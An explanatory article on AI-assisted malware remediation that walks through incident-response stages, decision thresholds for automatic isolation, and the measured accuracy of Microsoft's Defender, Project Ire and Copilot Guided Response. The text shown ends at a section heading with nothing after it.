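# AI-guided malware remediation and the risks of automated response

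## What happens after malware is detected

Malware remediation is the work of stopping malicious code that security software has found on a computer, finding out how far it has spread, removing it, closing the gap it came through and restoring whatever it damaged. For a long time, people made nearly all the decisions in this work, with some help from fixed rules. Statistical models and language models (the technology behind chatbots) now recommend many of the steps, and some products also carry them out. These steps can be drastic, and cutting a machine off the network or wiping its disk disrupts a healthy machine as much as an infected one.

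### One laptop, from alert to repair

An ordinary attack might begin at 6:40 on a Friday evening, when someone in an accounts department opens an attachment that looks like an invoice. The attachment starts a small program that only downloads more malware. The laptop runs endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records activity on the machine, detects attacks and can respond to them. The EDR records a document viewer launching a command program, which then contacts an address that no computer in the company has contacted before. The EDR raises an alert.

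The detection tool gives a verdict of malicious, suspicious or clean, which can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is something harmless that the tool labels malicious, such as an unusual but legitimate accounting add-on. A false negative is something malicious that the tool labels harmless, so nobody is alerted.

Even a very accurate detector produces many false positives, because real attacks are so rare among recorded events. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), a report by a security vendor, puts the ratio of serious investigations to raw events at close to one in ten billion. At that rate, a detector that correctly clears 99.9% of harmless events would still raise about ten million false alarms for every real threat. Vendors therefore filter events in several stages. In one two-week sample, Sophos narrowed 11.8 trillion events to 81,573 serious alerts, fewer than 50 per organisation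 on average.

Whatever gets through the filters goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that investigates alerts and responds to attacks. A company may staff its own SOC or hire one. CrowdStrike, another vendor, describes how an analyst there typically handles a suspicious file. She first looks up its digital fingerprint in lists of known malware. If nothing matches, she runs the file in a sandbox, a sealed environment where it can do no harm, and watches what it does. The sandbox run takes 15 minutes or more. The file may then go to a reverse engineer, if the team has one, who can spend hours analysing the code. CrowdStrike sells a tool that replaces this work, so it has an interest in making manual analysis sound slow.

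After the analyst agrees that the file is malicious, the system still has to be recovered. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) divides this work into six stages and counts a system as recovered only when all six are complete.

*Containment* means stopping the malware from spreading or communicating. For example, the EDR cuts the laptop off the network. Most incidents need some form of containment, according to *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards institute NIST. NIST also advises considering how long the measure should last, since an emergency block that has to be lifted within hours differs from a permanent fix.

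*Assessment* means working out the scope and severity of the attack. The analyst searches the records of every other machine for the same file and the same outside address. NIST calls this one of the hardest parts of incident response, and warns that a team that doesn't do it thoroughly may unknowingly leave the attack running on other machines.

*Preservation* means securing the evidence before anyone changes it, usually by copying the whole disk. Most malware cases never reach a court, so teams often skip the formal chain of custody, but they still need the data to learn what happened.

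*Eviction* means removing the malicious code and revoking the attacker's access. The second step is easy to forget, but if the malware copied the employee's password, the attacker can still log in after the laptop is wiped. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which covers more than 750 major incidents the vendor investigated, found that identity weaknesses played a material part in nearly 90% of them.

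*Hardening* closes the gap so that the same attack fails next time, for example by patching the document viewer. *Restoration* returns data, services and user access to working order. NIST tells teams to check backups for signs of compromise before they use them, and that advice has become more pressing. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly report of Google's incident response business Mandiant, describes ransomware groups in 2025 going after the backup systems themselves. (Ransomware is malware that encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment.)

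NIST uses "eradication" to cover both eviction and fixing the exploited weaknesses, and "recovery" for what Hammar and colleagues call "restoration."

In an example from Hammar and colleagues, a server running Windows XP is infected with a ransomware program called CryptoDefense. The correct plan has six actions, one per stage: to unplug the server and block its traffic to the attacker's machine, check the rest of the network for other computers contacting the same address, copy the disk, wipe it, replace Windows XP with an operating system that still receives security updates, and restore the data from a trusted backup. In real cases, actions and stages often don't match one to one. For example, filtering out a flood of hostile traffic can both contain an attack and evict the attacker. The order also matters, because a disk copied after the wipe would no longer contain the evidence.

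According to NIST, response teams once usually finished within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. Hammar and colleagues cite a study that found an average of 73 days. These figures cover entire incidents across an organisation. A single infected laptop can be back in use much sooner, provided that the assessment stage was right that no other machines were infected.

### Four generations of tool

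In the oldest form of automatic response, antivirus software quarantines a file that matches a known pattern so that it cannot run. Machine learning may well have helped detect the file, but the response follows an if-then rule that a person wrote beforehand. NIST recommends that organisations consider this sort of automation for several containment steps, including moving a compromised machine onto an isolated repair network.

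The next development was the playbook, a response procedure that experts write in advance and software can run from start to finish. Such software is sold as SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response). For the laptop in accounts, a playbook might read: if the verdict is malicious and the machine is not a server, isolate it, open a ticket and notify the user. Hammar and colleagues list the usual complaints, which are that playbooks need experts to configure them, become outdated as attacks and networks change, and contain generic steps that can be hard for a non-expert to carry out. Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI*, which carries an announcement by SentinelOne, a vendor selling a replacement for playbooks, describes them as decision trees that break when events depart from the script. A large advantage of playbooks is that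 anybody can read one beforehand and know exactly what it will do.

A third generation uses statistical models to recommend a response. Much of this research relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions work. Nobody can run thousands of practice attacks on a live company network, so the program trains in a simulator. Hammar and colleagues note that accurate simulators rarely exist, and that CAGE-2, a standard test in the field, covers only around 20 attacker actions and countermeasures. Many more things can go wrong in a real office. Statistical models are better established one step earlier, in producing and filtering verdicts. Sophos cites the security company Kaspersky, whose managed service processed about 400,000 alerts in 2025. AI-based filtering removed false positives before analysts saw them, and 39,000 alerts went on for further investigation.

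The newest tools are response agents, which are language models that investigate incidents and can call tools that change systems. An agent reads the alert, queries the logs, uses what it finds to decide what to look at next, and may then isolate a laptop from the network. Because the sequence of steps isn't written in advance, an agent can handle a case that no playbook covers, but nobody can review the sequence beforehand.

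Products mix all four, and the marketing often doesn't make clear which is which. CrowdStrike's Malware Analysis Agent is an example. Software on each computer flags suspicious files using behavioural rules and machine learning. Other tools then run the file in a sandbox, compare it with more than 5,000 handmade detection patterns and search a library of over 8.5 billion samples for related ones. The agent coordinates these tools, writes a report with a classification and a confidence score, and recommends fixes. It can then isolate machines and block the attacker's servers. The pattern matching is ordinary automation, the flagging is partly statistical, and the coordination is what CrowdStrike means by an AI agent. CrowdStrike doesn't specify whether a model or a preset workflow triggers the isolation.

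If a person wrote the rule "isolate any laptop with a malicious verdict", the isolation is ordinary automation, even if AI produced the verdict. If a language model compared isolating the laptop with stopping one process and chose isolation, the response itself is AI. The distinction matters because a bad rule makes the same mistake every time, while a model may handle the same case well one day and badly the next.

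Sophos divides the work in roughly the same way. Specialised detection models find the threat in the stream of events, and a layer of reasoning models above them gathers evidence, suggests explanations and coordinates a limited set of responses. Sophos believes the reasoning models can't replace the detectors, which depend on private incident data and a baseline of what is normal for each customer.

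### Why minutes matter

The main argument for letting software act alone is speed. Nearly all the supporting figures come from companies that sell faster response, which is a reason to read them carefully but not to dismiss them.

Breakout time is the interval between an intruder's first access and the first move to another system. CrowdStrike's *Global Threat Report* (2026) found that it averaged 29 minutes for criminal groups in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. Palo Alto Networks measured the time from first access to data theft. In the fastest quarter of intrusions, it was 72 minutes, down from 285 minutes a year earlier (SecureWorld, *The Machine-Speed Mandate*).

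Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to a second group, which deploys the ransomware. Kutscher reports that the median time to that hand-off in Mandiant's data fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the original break-in. He concludes that defenders should treat routine malware alerts as urgent, because a seemingly minor infection may be the first stage of a much more serious attack. However, Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that hand-offs of this kind appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations.

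Attackers deliberately choose times like Friday evening. Sophos's *Active Adversary Report* (2026) found that they launched 88% of ransomware payloads outside business hours. The sample was 661 cases in 70 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware activity peaks outside business hours* (2026). If an approval request waits until Monday morning, the files will often be encrypted before anyone answers it.

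Some intruders are patient. Dwell time is how long an attacker stays inside before anyone notices. Mandiant's median rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025, while Sophos's fell to three. Both figures can be right because the two companies have different clients. Mandiant's caseload includes many spies and North Korean operatives posing as remote IT workers, and the median for those two groups was 122 days. *Stay Ahead of Ransomware* (Chapman, 2026), written for the training organisation SANS, notes that each vendor's statistics describe its own caseload and may not match those of other vendors. The speed figures strongly support fast containment of criminal malware, but the case is much weaker for a patient spy, because a few more hours of watching might reveal the other machines he controls. NIST lists this as a standard trade-off and adds that deliberate delay is dangerous because the attacker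 may use the time to extend the attack.

Responding quickly on the laptop also doesn't help against attacks that never touch it. CrowdStrike's later *Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data from online business software in under five minutes. Isolating a laptop does nothing to stop such an attack, so the useful response is to revoke the account's access.

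A SOC therefore risks damage whether it waits or acts. A delay of a few minutes can be enough for ransomware to encrypt systems or spread across the network, as Hammar and colleagues point out. But a response to a false detection can cause the kind of outage it was meant to prevent, for example when a tool mistakes a backup program for ransomware and isolates the payroll server. NIST suggests automating some containment and eviction steps, but says that human responders must also be able to choose their own. It notes that the most disruptive decisions, such as shutting down a critical service, may belong to an organisation's leadership.

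### How far deployment had got by late 2026

AI has sped up the investigation more than the response. Sophos describes a typical case in which software recommends containment within minutes, but the customer's rules then require a change ticket, a maintenance window and a wait of up to 48 hours. Vendors' solution is to let the software act without the ticket.

Few organisations had taken that step, according to a 2026 survey of chief information security officers by the software company Splunk, which Sophos cites. In the survey, 40% used generative AI somewhere in their security work, but only 6% had agentic AI (systems that take steps by themselves) in active use. Another 39% were exploring it. Sophos also advises caution because most deployed assistants start every session with no memory that yesterday's identical alert was harmless, or that blocking a certain range of addresses last month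 broke the company's remote access. Until that changes, Sophos expects them to remain useful assistants rather than autonomous operators.

The clearest sign of movement since then is SentinelOne's August 2026 announcement that its Purple AI product could now investigate alerts, reach verdicts and execute responses, within limits that each customer sets on what it may do without approval. The investigation feature had been running in customers' networks since June. By SentinelOne's count, it handled more than 8,500 critical investigations a day, and over a third of eligible customers had it running. The company also reported more than 5,000 critical alerts investigated in one recent weekend, well below the 17,000 that the daily rate implies for two days. The announcement doesn't explain the gap, which might reflect quieter weekends or an earlier date for the weekend figure.

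These investigations use logs to reach a verdict, and a mistaken verdict harms nobody until something acts on it. In the same announcement, the workflow features that connect those verdicts to automatic action were only "expected to be generally available later this quarter". SentinelOne did not report how many machines its software had isolated or repaired without human approval, or how often its verdicts were wrong.

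## How a tool decides whether to act and what to recommend

A response tool needs a rule for when a verdict is good enough to act on. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, provides a simple rule that uses three numbers. Most of the practical difficulty is in determining those numbers.

### When acting is worth the risk

Let *p* be the probability that a detection is right. Let *C* be the harm done by acting when the detection is wrong, such as cutting an uninfected laptop off the network while its owner is trying to pay suppliers. Let *L* be the loss that acting now would prevent if the malware is real.

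If the tool acts, there is a probability of 1 − *p* that it hits a healthy machine, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If it does nothing, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. Acting is the better choice when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Only the ratio of *C* to *L* matters, so they can be in dollars or in hours of lost work, as long as both use the same unit.

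For an ordinary laptop, suppose that isolating it wrongly does 1 unit of harm and isolating it in time prevents 20. The threshold is 1/21, or about 0.05, so the tool should isolate the laptop even when there is a 90% chance that nothing is wrong with it. People leave a building when the fire alarm rings for much the same reason, since most alarms are false but leaving needlessly wastes only ten minutes.

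Suppose that wrongly isolating a critical server costs 200 units, because the whole company stops taking orders, and that *L* is still 20. The threshold is then 200/220, or about 0.91. A detection with a 50% chance of being right would justify isolating the laptop immediately, but the server should stay up until someone has checked the detection.

The server example holds *L* at 20 to show the effect of *C* alone, but malware on a critical server can often do far more damage than malware on a laptop. If *L* were 2,000, the server's threshold would drop to about 0.09, and the tool should isolate the server almost as readily as the laptop. A rule that software must never act on important servers therefore only makes sense if an outage is much worse than an infection, which is far from obvious with ransomware.

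The formula assumes that *p* is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the detections a tool gives a probability of 0.9 are right. Many models produce scores between 0 and 1 that aren't calibrated probabilities. If a tool reports 0.95 for detections that are right only 70% of the time, it will take down servers it should have left alone.

It also assumes that the action works. Isolating a laptop prevents little if the attacker is already using a stolen password elsewhere. If isolation succeeds only half the time, the expected saving halves, and the thresholds rise from 0.05 to 0.09 for the laptop and from 0.91 to 0.95 for the server.

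A tool usually has options between acting fully and doing nothing. It can take ten minutes to gather more evidence, and the relevant *L* is then only the damage the malware would do in that time. That may be nearly all the damage if ransomware is already encrypting files, or almost none if a small downloader hasn't fetched anything yet. The tool can also choose a milder action. Quarantining one file is usually much less disruptive than isolating the whole machine, and an administrator can restore the file, so a tool can reasonably quarantine on weaker evidence than isolation would require.

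Microsoft researchers Freitas and Gharib (2024) suggest in *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* that full automation requires a confidence level such as 99%, so that a tool doesn't accidentally disable critical equipment. They add that this requirement often makes full automation impractical. By the formula, 0.99 is the right threshold when a wrong action does 99 times as much harm as a correct one prevents. That may be true of some servers, but a 99% threshold would be far too cautious for the laptop above.

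### Why most detections of rare malware are wrong

Real attacks are rare, which is why Sophos' event counts included so many false alarms. That rarity also makes *p* much lower than a detector's advertised accuracy suggests.

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector has a recall of 99%, meaning it catches 99% of the malicious files, and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning it wrongly flags one harmless file in a thousand. It flags 99 malicious files and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its detections are right. This share is the detector's *precision*, and without further evidence it is also the best estimate of *p* for any one detection.

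At 9%, isolating laptops is still worthwhile under the formula. If each detection came from a different laptop, isolating all of them would cause about 1,000 units of disruption to healthy machines and prevent 1,980 units of damage. On critical servers, the same policy would cause about 200,000 units of disruption to prevent the same amount of damage. Even with laptops, a company whose tool isolated ten healthy machines for every infected one would probably lose trust in it and switch it off within a week. The 1 unit assumed for *C* doesn't include that loss of trust.

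Reducing the false-positive rate helps a great deal:

| False-positive rate | True detections | False detections | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | about 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 99 | about 10 | 91% |

Reaching the server's threshold takes a hundredfold improvement, which a single detector may never achieve. An easier way is to run a second test on the files that the first detector flagged. If that test confirms 90% of the malicious files and clears 99% of the harmless ones, about 89 true detections and 10 false ones remain, and precision rises from 9% to 90%. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes. If both flag any file that hides its code, the second will repeat the first's errors.

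The same arithmetic explains why a detector's precision is often lower in an office than in a laboratory. In a test on 1,000 malicious files and 1,000 harmless ones, the original detector would raise 990 true alerts and one false alert, giving it a precision of 99.9%, compared with 9% in the company.

### How Microsoft Defender investigates an alert

Microsoft Defender's automated investigation, for example, collects more evidence before it acts. Microsoft describes the version for individual computers, Defender for Endpoint, as combining inspection algorithms with procedures that human analysts use. Until September 2026, customers could watch the investigation run as a separate process.

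An alert usually started a Defender investigation, though an analyst could also start one manually. When a malicious file triggered an alert on a laptop, Defender opened an incident and began investigating the laptop. While the investigation was running, Defender added any further alerts from that laptop and any alerts about the same file on other machines.

Defender then gave each piece of evidence a separate verdict of malicious, suspicious or no threats found. On the laptop, the evidence might include the attachment, the program it started and a scheduled task that restarts that program each morning. Judging items separately lets the tool remove the bad ones and leave the rest of the machine working.

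Each verdict could lead to an action suited to the item, such as quarantining a file, stopping a service or removing a scheduled task. Microsoft lists additional, stronger actions for Defender XDR, a broader product that also covers email and user accounts. These include isolating a device and blocking a web address. The customer's settings determine whether these actions happen immediately or wait for approval. Some alerts don't trigger an investigation, and an investigation can end without any action.

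If Defender found the same malicious item on another machine, it expanded the investigation to that machine and ran a general security playbook there. If it found the item on ten or more, it needed a person's approval before going further. Microsoft doesn't say why it chose ten, but the limit roughly accounts for blast radius, since acting on a wrong verdict across a department does far more harm than acting on one laptop. Customers could also undo completed actions, which reduces the harm from a mistake and so justifies acting at a lower *p*.

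This process has become harder to see. According to Microsoft's *Automated investigation and response (AIR) integrated into antivirus with manual triggering removed* (2026), automated investigation in Defender for Endpoint would stop running as a separate feature in early September. Its protections are now part of the always-on antivirus software. Analysts can no longer start an investigation by hand and must run a full antivirus scan instead. Customers' playbooks that used to start investigations no longer work. Automated investigation for Office 365 email is unchanged.

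Microsoft says the change saves customers work, and it probably does, since the response no longer requires anyone to set up or start an investigation. The company also acknowledges that automated investigations on endpoints no longer appear as a distinct type in customers' records, which may affect how customers monitor and report on these investigations.

Organisations now have a way to measure how often Defender is right on their own machines, at least on Linux. Releasebot's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes Microsoft's notices, lists an audit mode added in August that raises malware alerts without quarantining files or stopping programs. A team could run it for a month, check each alert and count how many were correct. This would give an estimate of *p* at the organisation's real base rate, which no vendor's test set can provide.

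### From file analysis to automatic blocking

In August 2025, Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* introduced the company's prototype, which uses a language model to reverse engineer files that automated tools can't classify.

Ire receives a file without information about its origin. Conventional tools first identify the file's type and structure, then map the order in which its parts can run. The language model works through the program's functions, calling decompilers (tools that turn machine code into more readable code) and other software as needed. It adds each finding to a log called the chain of evidence. A checking tool, which draws on statements from Microsoft's malware experts, can compare the claims in Ire's report with that log. Ire then classifies the file as malicious or benign.

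The log matters because no automatic test can confirm whether a program is malicious, whereas a tool that writes software can run the result to see whether it works. Many features of malware, such as protection against reverse engineering, also appear in legitimate programs.

Microsoft first tested Ire on Windows drivers, the programs Windows uses to control hardware. The malicious drivers came from a public database of drivers that attackers use, and the harmless ones came from Windows Update. Ire classified 90% of the drivers correctly. It caught 83% of the malicious drivers and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones. Of the drivers it flagged, 98% were malicious.

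Those figures are consistent only if roughly half of the drivers were malicious. Among a million files with 100 malicious ones, the same error rates would produce 83 true detections and about 20,000 false ones, so fewer than one in 200 detections would be correct. Microsoft wants Ire to eventually classify files from any source, and its Defender software scans more than a billion devices a month. A 2% false-positive rate is much too high for that, though it would not matter if Ire analyzed only the most suspicious files.

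The second test was closer to the job Ire would do at first. It used nearly 4,000 files that none of Microsoft's automated tools could classify and that were waiting for human experts to review them. All were newer than the language models' training data. Precision was 0.89, recall 0.26 and the false-positive rate 4%. These rates imply that about 2,200 of the files were malicious, and that Ire found about 570 of them and wrongly flagged about 70 harmless files.

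Ire finds only a quarter of the malware but is usually right when it flags a file, which is fairly encouraging for automatic blocking. A tool like this can act on the files it flags and leave the rest to people. But if Ire labelled every remaining file benign, nearly half of those verdicts were wrong. A team could sensibly use the malicious verdicts to decide what to block, but using the benign ones to close cases would be a serious mistake.

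Ire has already contributed to automatic blocking. For one sample from an advanced persistent threat (a skilled group that pursues chosen targets over a long period), it was the first reverse engineer at Microsoft, human or machine, to write what the company calls a conviction case, a detection strong enough to justify blocking a file automatically. Defender now blocks that sample. Microsoft's *Project Ire* page reports further conviction cases but doesn't give their number. It still says Ire "will ship" inside Defender, under the name Binary Analyzer, so these cases don't show how it performs in routine use.

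The details in a verdict matter as well as the label. In a more recent example, from May 2026, Microsoft's researchers gave Ire a sample that only one of 72 security products on the scanning site VirusTotal had flagged. A week later, the count was seven of 70. According to Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen*, Ire classified the file as malicious. One function had a name that suggested it intercepted network traffic, but its code only made the malware start whenever the user logged in. Ire noted the suspicious name without reporting any interception.

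If Ire had relied on the name, defenders might have looked for a network driver that didn't exist. The correct description points them to the startup entry, which someone has to remove or the malware will try to run again. But Microsoft chose this case to publish, and one success doesn't show how often Ire describes files correctly.

### What Copilot Guided Response recommends

An analyst has to decide whether an incident is real and what to do about it. Copilot Guided Response, which Microsoft launched in April 2024, suggests answers to both questions. Freitas and Gharib explain how it works in much more detail than security companies usually give. Despite the Copilot name, it doesn't rely on a language model. At launch, it used older statistical methods, while the other four skills in Microsoft's Copilot for Security relied on language models.

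The system works on incidents, which are groups of alerts that share something, such as a user, a file or an internet address. It has two trained models and a search function.

The triage model classifies each incident as a true positive (a real attack), a false positive, or a benign positive (roughly, a real but harmless event). An administrator testing a new tool might cause a benign positive.

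The action model analyzes individual alerts and recommends containing a user account, isolating a machine or stopping a virtual machine (a software-based computer that shares hardware with others). Rules written by security experts then identify which account or machine the recommendation applies to. In 2024, the model could not yet recommend quarantining a file, deleting an email or blocking an address. It could recommend isolating the infected laptop in the accounts department, but not removing the attachment.

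The search function finds up to five similar incidents from the same organisation in the previous 180 days. It looks first for incidents that set off the same combination of detectors, and then for ones with similar numerical descriptions. This lets an analyst see how colleagues handled comparable cases.

Microsoft retrained the two models every week on customers' records. Each alert came with 67 numerical features that Microsoft's security researchers helped design, plus five labels giving the organisation, the detector, the product, the category of threat and the severity. The pipeline added up the features of all the alerts in an incident. If analysts had given an incident conflicting grades, Microsoft used the majority grade and counted a tie as a real attack.

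The labels can take a very large number of values, since some regions have more than 100,000 detectors and up to 50,000 organisations. The pipeline therefore merged any detector or organisation with fewer than ten alerts into a generic category. It then used principal component analysis, a standard compression method, to reduce tens of thousands of columns to about 40 numbers that kept 95% of the variation. Because of the merging, the models can learn very little about a detector that rarely fires. They also depend entirely on existing detectors, so they cannot recommend a response to an attack that those detectors miss.

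Each model is a random forest, a set of a few hundred decision trees that vote on the answer. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the data, and each tree learns from a slightly different sample. Microsoft used 70% of the data for training, 10% for choosing the settings and 20% for testing. The finished models processed new alerts every 15 minutes and gave a recommendation only when their confidence was above a cut-off chosen to make about 90% of recommendations correct.

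By the formula, a threshold of 0.9 fits a case where a mistake does nine times as much harm as a correct action does good. But these recommendations go to an analyst, so a mistake may waste only a few minutes of her time. It can do serious harm if she accepts it without checking. Anyone who used the same recommendations to isolate machines automatically would need to choose the threshold again, separately for laptops and servers.

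### How accurate the recommendations were

Freitas and Gharib report results from 12 of the geographic regions in which the system ran:

| Task | What counted as correct | Result in tests | Coverage in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade the incident | The customer's own grade | Precision 0.87, recall 0.86 | 41% of incidents |
| Recommend an action | The action the customer took | F1 score 0.99 | 62% |
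| Find similar incidents | The judgement of Microsoft's researchers | 94% relevant | 98% of incidents |

The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The averages give each grade or action equal weight, so a model can't score well by always choosing the most common one. Coverage is how often the system made a recommendation after Microsoft applied its cut-offs.

The 0.99 is the most impressive number in the table, but it's the least useful for judging whether a tool should act. Microsoft trained and tested the action model only on alerts where an analyst had taken one of the three actions, and the model had to identify which one. Doing nothing wasn't a possible answer, even though analysts take no action on most alerts. Freitas and Gharib attribute the high score partly to how simple this task is, and they say the data doesn't fully capture what happens in a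 SOC.

The triage results bear more directly on whether to act. The paper gives full counts of customers' grades and the model's predictions for 9,160 incidents in one region. Customers had graded 1,149 of these as real attacks. The model classified 929 of those as real attacks, 170 as benign and 50 as false alarms.

Freitas and Gharib describe missed attacks as rare, at 2.4%, but that is 220 incidents as a share of all 9,160, most of which were not attacks. The model missed 19% of the real attacks, and this is the figure a security team needs to judge how many attacks it would miss by trusting the model. The model also labelled 128 harmless incidents as attacks. These were only 1.6% of the harmless incidents, but because harmless incidents were so much more common than attacks, they made up 12% of the incidents the model labelled as attacks.

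The 19% may overstate the problem for two reasons. First, these counts come from the version of the model with the best overall balance of precision and recall, whereas the deployed version gives no grade when its confidence is lower. That should reduce the errors, although it leaves 59% of incidents ungraded. Second, many of the disagreements may be about definitions. About 81% of all the errors in that region involved the benign-positive grade, which has no standard meaning and which analysts within the same SOC use differently.

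To test the search function, Microsoft's security researchers picked one recommended match for each of 1,000 random incidents and judged whether it was relevant. They found 94% of the matches relevant and 2% clearly dissimilar. Matches were worse for small organisations, which have little history to search, and for very large incidents with hundreds of alerts, where an analyst presumably most wants to know what worked last time.

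Microsoft also tracked whether customers confirmed or dismissed its recommendations, and 89% of the responses were positive. Most of those who responded found the suggestions acceptable, but that doesn't mean the suggestions were right, because a response counts as positive even when an analyst confirms a wrong grade at the end of a long shift.

### Learning from analysts means learning their mistakes

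The triage and action scores all measure agreement with customers' analysts, but the formula at the start of this section requires the probability that the malware is real. The two are the same only if the analysts are always right.

Suppose one detector at a company raises false alarms every night when the backup runs, and the analysts get into the habit of closing its alerts as benign. The model's inputs include the organisation and detector each alert came from, so it learns to recommend "benign" for that detector. When the detector picks up real ransomware one night, the model still recommends "benign" and a tired analyst agrees.

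The test can't reveal this error because its answer key comes from the same analysts. If they closed the ransomware incident as benign, a model that correctly called it an attack would lose points, while one that repeated their mistake would get full marks. Good classifiers may well lose points in a similar way. In Help Net Security's *Project Ire*, Mike Walker of Microsoft says that in several cases Ire contradicted a human expert and was right. He doesn't say how many, or how often it contradicted an expert and was wrong.

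The training data is also incomplete. Analysts don't grade every incident, and Freitas and Gharib acknowledge that this biases the data, because some types of incident never receive a grade. An analyst's records contain only what she did. If she isolated a machine and the attack stopped, nobody knows whether stopping one process would have been enough. If she did nothing and nothing happened, the alert may have been harmless, or the attacker may have been waiting.

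The system's mistakes can also reinforce themselves. It trained every week on recent grades, and some of those grades presumably came from analysts who had just accepted its recommendations. Freitas and Gharib don't describe any step that separates these from grades that analysts reached on their own. Without one, the system could train on its own error the following week as if an analyst had independently confirmed it.

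Analysts are still worth learning from, and not only because there is no better alternative. They know about disruption from a response that no detector can measure. A hospital's analysts may avoid isolating a particular machine because it runs a scanner that patients need. A model that learns this has in effect learned that *C* is high for that machine, even though nobody specified the value. One of the system's explicit aims was to adapt to each SOC's preferences.

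If analysts never isolate a certain server, they may be protecting a vital service, or they may have been ignoring its alerts for years. Both can produce the same record, so a random forest trained on the analysts' actions can't distinguish them. To do so, someone would have to estimate the probability of infection from independently checked cases and set the cost of an outage explicitly. The organisation could then debate both numbers.

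Microsoft released a dataset called GUIDE along with the paper, so outside researchers can examine some of this themselves. GUIDE covers two weeks of security incidents at about 6,100 organisations. It contains a million incidents that customers graded, 1.6 million alerts and more than 13 million pieces of evidence, such as files and addresses. Microsoft replaced identifying details with random codes and slightly altered the times of events.

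GUIDE is valuable because companies in this field rarely publish real data, but it covers triage much better than response. Only about 26,000 of its alerts, fewer than 2%, have a record of how the customer responded. Analysts also assigned its grades, so a model that scores higher on GUIDE may just be better at predicting what analysts will say.

### What has followed since 2024

The scores above describe the system in 2024, and Microsoft has since added tools based on language models. Its June 2026 notices, collected in Releasebot's *Microsoft Defender XDR Updates & Release Notes* (2026), mention a Phishing Triage Agent and a Security Alert Triage Agent. The most detailed figures are for a third tool, which looks for attacks that existing alerts missed.

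*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes the Dynamic Threat Detection Agent. It starts from an existing incident, builds a timeline of related activity and then looks for evidence for and against several explanations, including innocent ones. If it finds malicious activity that the original alerts didn't cover, it raises a new alert with remediation advice, such as isolating a machine or resetting a password. When the language model's output repeatedly fails basic validity checks, the system discards the affected step or alert. Other Copilot systems grade incidents.

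Over 120 days, customers graded 1,088 of the tool's alerts and judged 80.1% of them correct. That is far above the threshold for isolating the laptop in the first example, but below the 0.91 needed for the critical server. The figure again rests on customers' opinions, which came from only 208 of the tens of thousands of organisations that had the tool. Customers who grade alerts may not be typical.

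Freitas and Gharib also tested the agent by hiding known malicious activity and checking whether the agent could find it. It reached an F1 score of 0.78 with the language model GPT-5.4 and 0.66 with the older GPT-4.1. The choice of language model therefore makes a large difference, and an accuracy figure may be out of date once the vendor changes the model.

The agent's language-model use costs a median of $2.04 per investigation, which is cheap enough to examine incidents that no person would have time for. By Microsoft's internal measurements, an organisation can face up to 232 incidents a day, and 51% are never resolved. But an investigation takes a median of 28 minutes, and by CrowdStrike's figures, the average criminal intruder moved to a second machine in 29. If a tool waits for this agent to finish before isolating the first machine, it may often be too late to stop the attack from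 spreading.

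## What each fix does to an infected machine

Isolating the laptop first would give a slow investigation time to finish, but the malware would still be on it. The other actions a team can take vary widely in how much they remove and how easy they are to reverse. The table lists seven, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Action | What it changes | What it leaves behind | What it can break | How to undo it |
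|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a process | The program stops running | Its file, its restart settings and any other malware | Unsaved work, or a service that other people are using | Start the program again, though the contents of its memory are gone |
| Quarantine a file | The file moves to a locked store where it can't run | Restart settings, other components and changes the malware has already made | Legitimate software that needs the file | Release the file |
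| Remove restart settings | The malware no longer starts with Windows | The malware's files and any copy already running | Legitimate programs that start the same way | Recreate the settings, if the tool kept a record |
| Disable an account | Nobody can newly sign in with it | Malware on the machine, other stolen accounts and sometimes open sessions | The owner's work, and software that signs in with the account | Enable the account again |
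| Isolate the machine | It can no longer reach the network, usually apart from the security software's own connection | Malware that keeps running on the machine | Anything that needs the network, including other machines that rely on this one | Lift the isolation |
| Roll back changed files | Earlier versions replace the current ones | Stolen data and passwords, and any malware in the earlier versions | Legitimate work done since then | Restore the newer versions, if the tool kept them |
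| Wipe and rebuild | A fresh system replaces everything on the disk | Stolen data and passwords, copies on other machines and, rarely, malware in the hardware's built-in software | Files and settings that nobody backed up | Restore a full copy of the disk, if someone made one first |

An action's severity also depends on its target. Disabling one clerk's account stops her from working, but disabling the account the backup software uses could stop every backup in the company. Removing a legitimate setting, such as a security certificate, can break programs unrelated to the malware.

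Microsoft marks two of Defender XDR's device actions as reversible, isolating a device and restricting which programs may run on it. It also lets customers release files from quarantine. But if a tool wrongly isolates the payroll server at noon and someone lifts the isolation at four, the company has still gone four hours without the server. Reversibility therefore lowers *C*, the harm from a wrong action, only if somebody notices the mistake quickly.

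Even when the verdict is right, an action can do less than its name suggests. Isolation doesn't stop ransomware that is already encrypting the laptop's own files, so the tool has to stop the process as well. After an account is disabled, an attacker who is already signed in may be able to carry on until someone ends the session. Some malware runs two programs that restart each other, so stopping them one at a time doesn't work. SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report Enterprise Endpoint Security* (2026), a comparison of six business products, deducts two points when a product keeps blocking a threat but never removes it.

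### Why deleting the detected file is not enough

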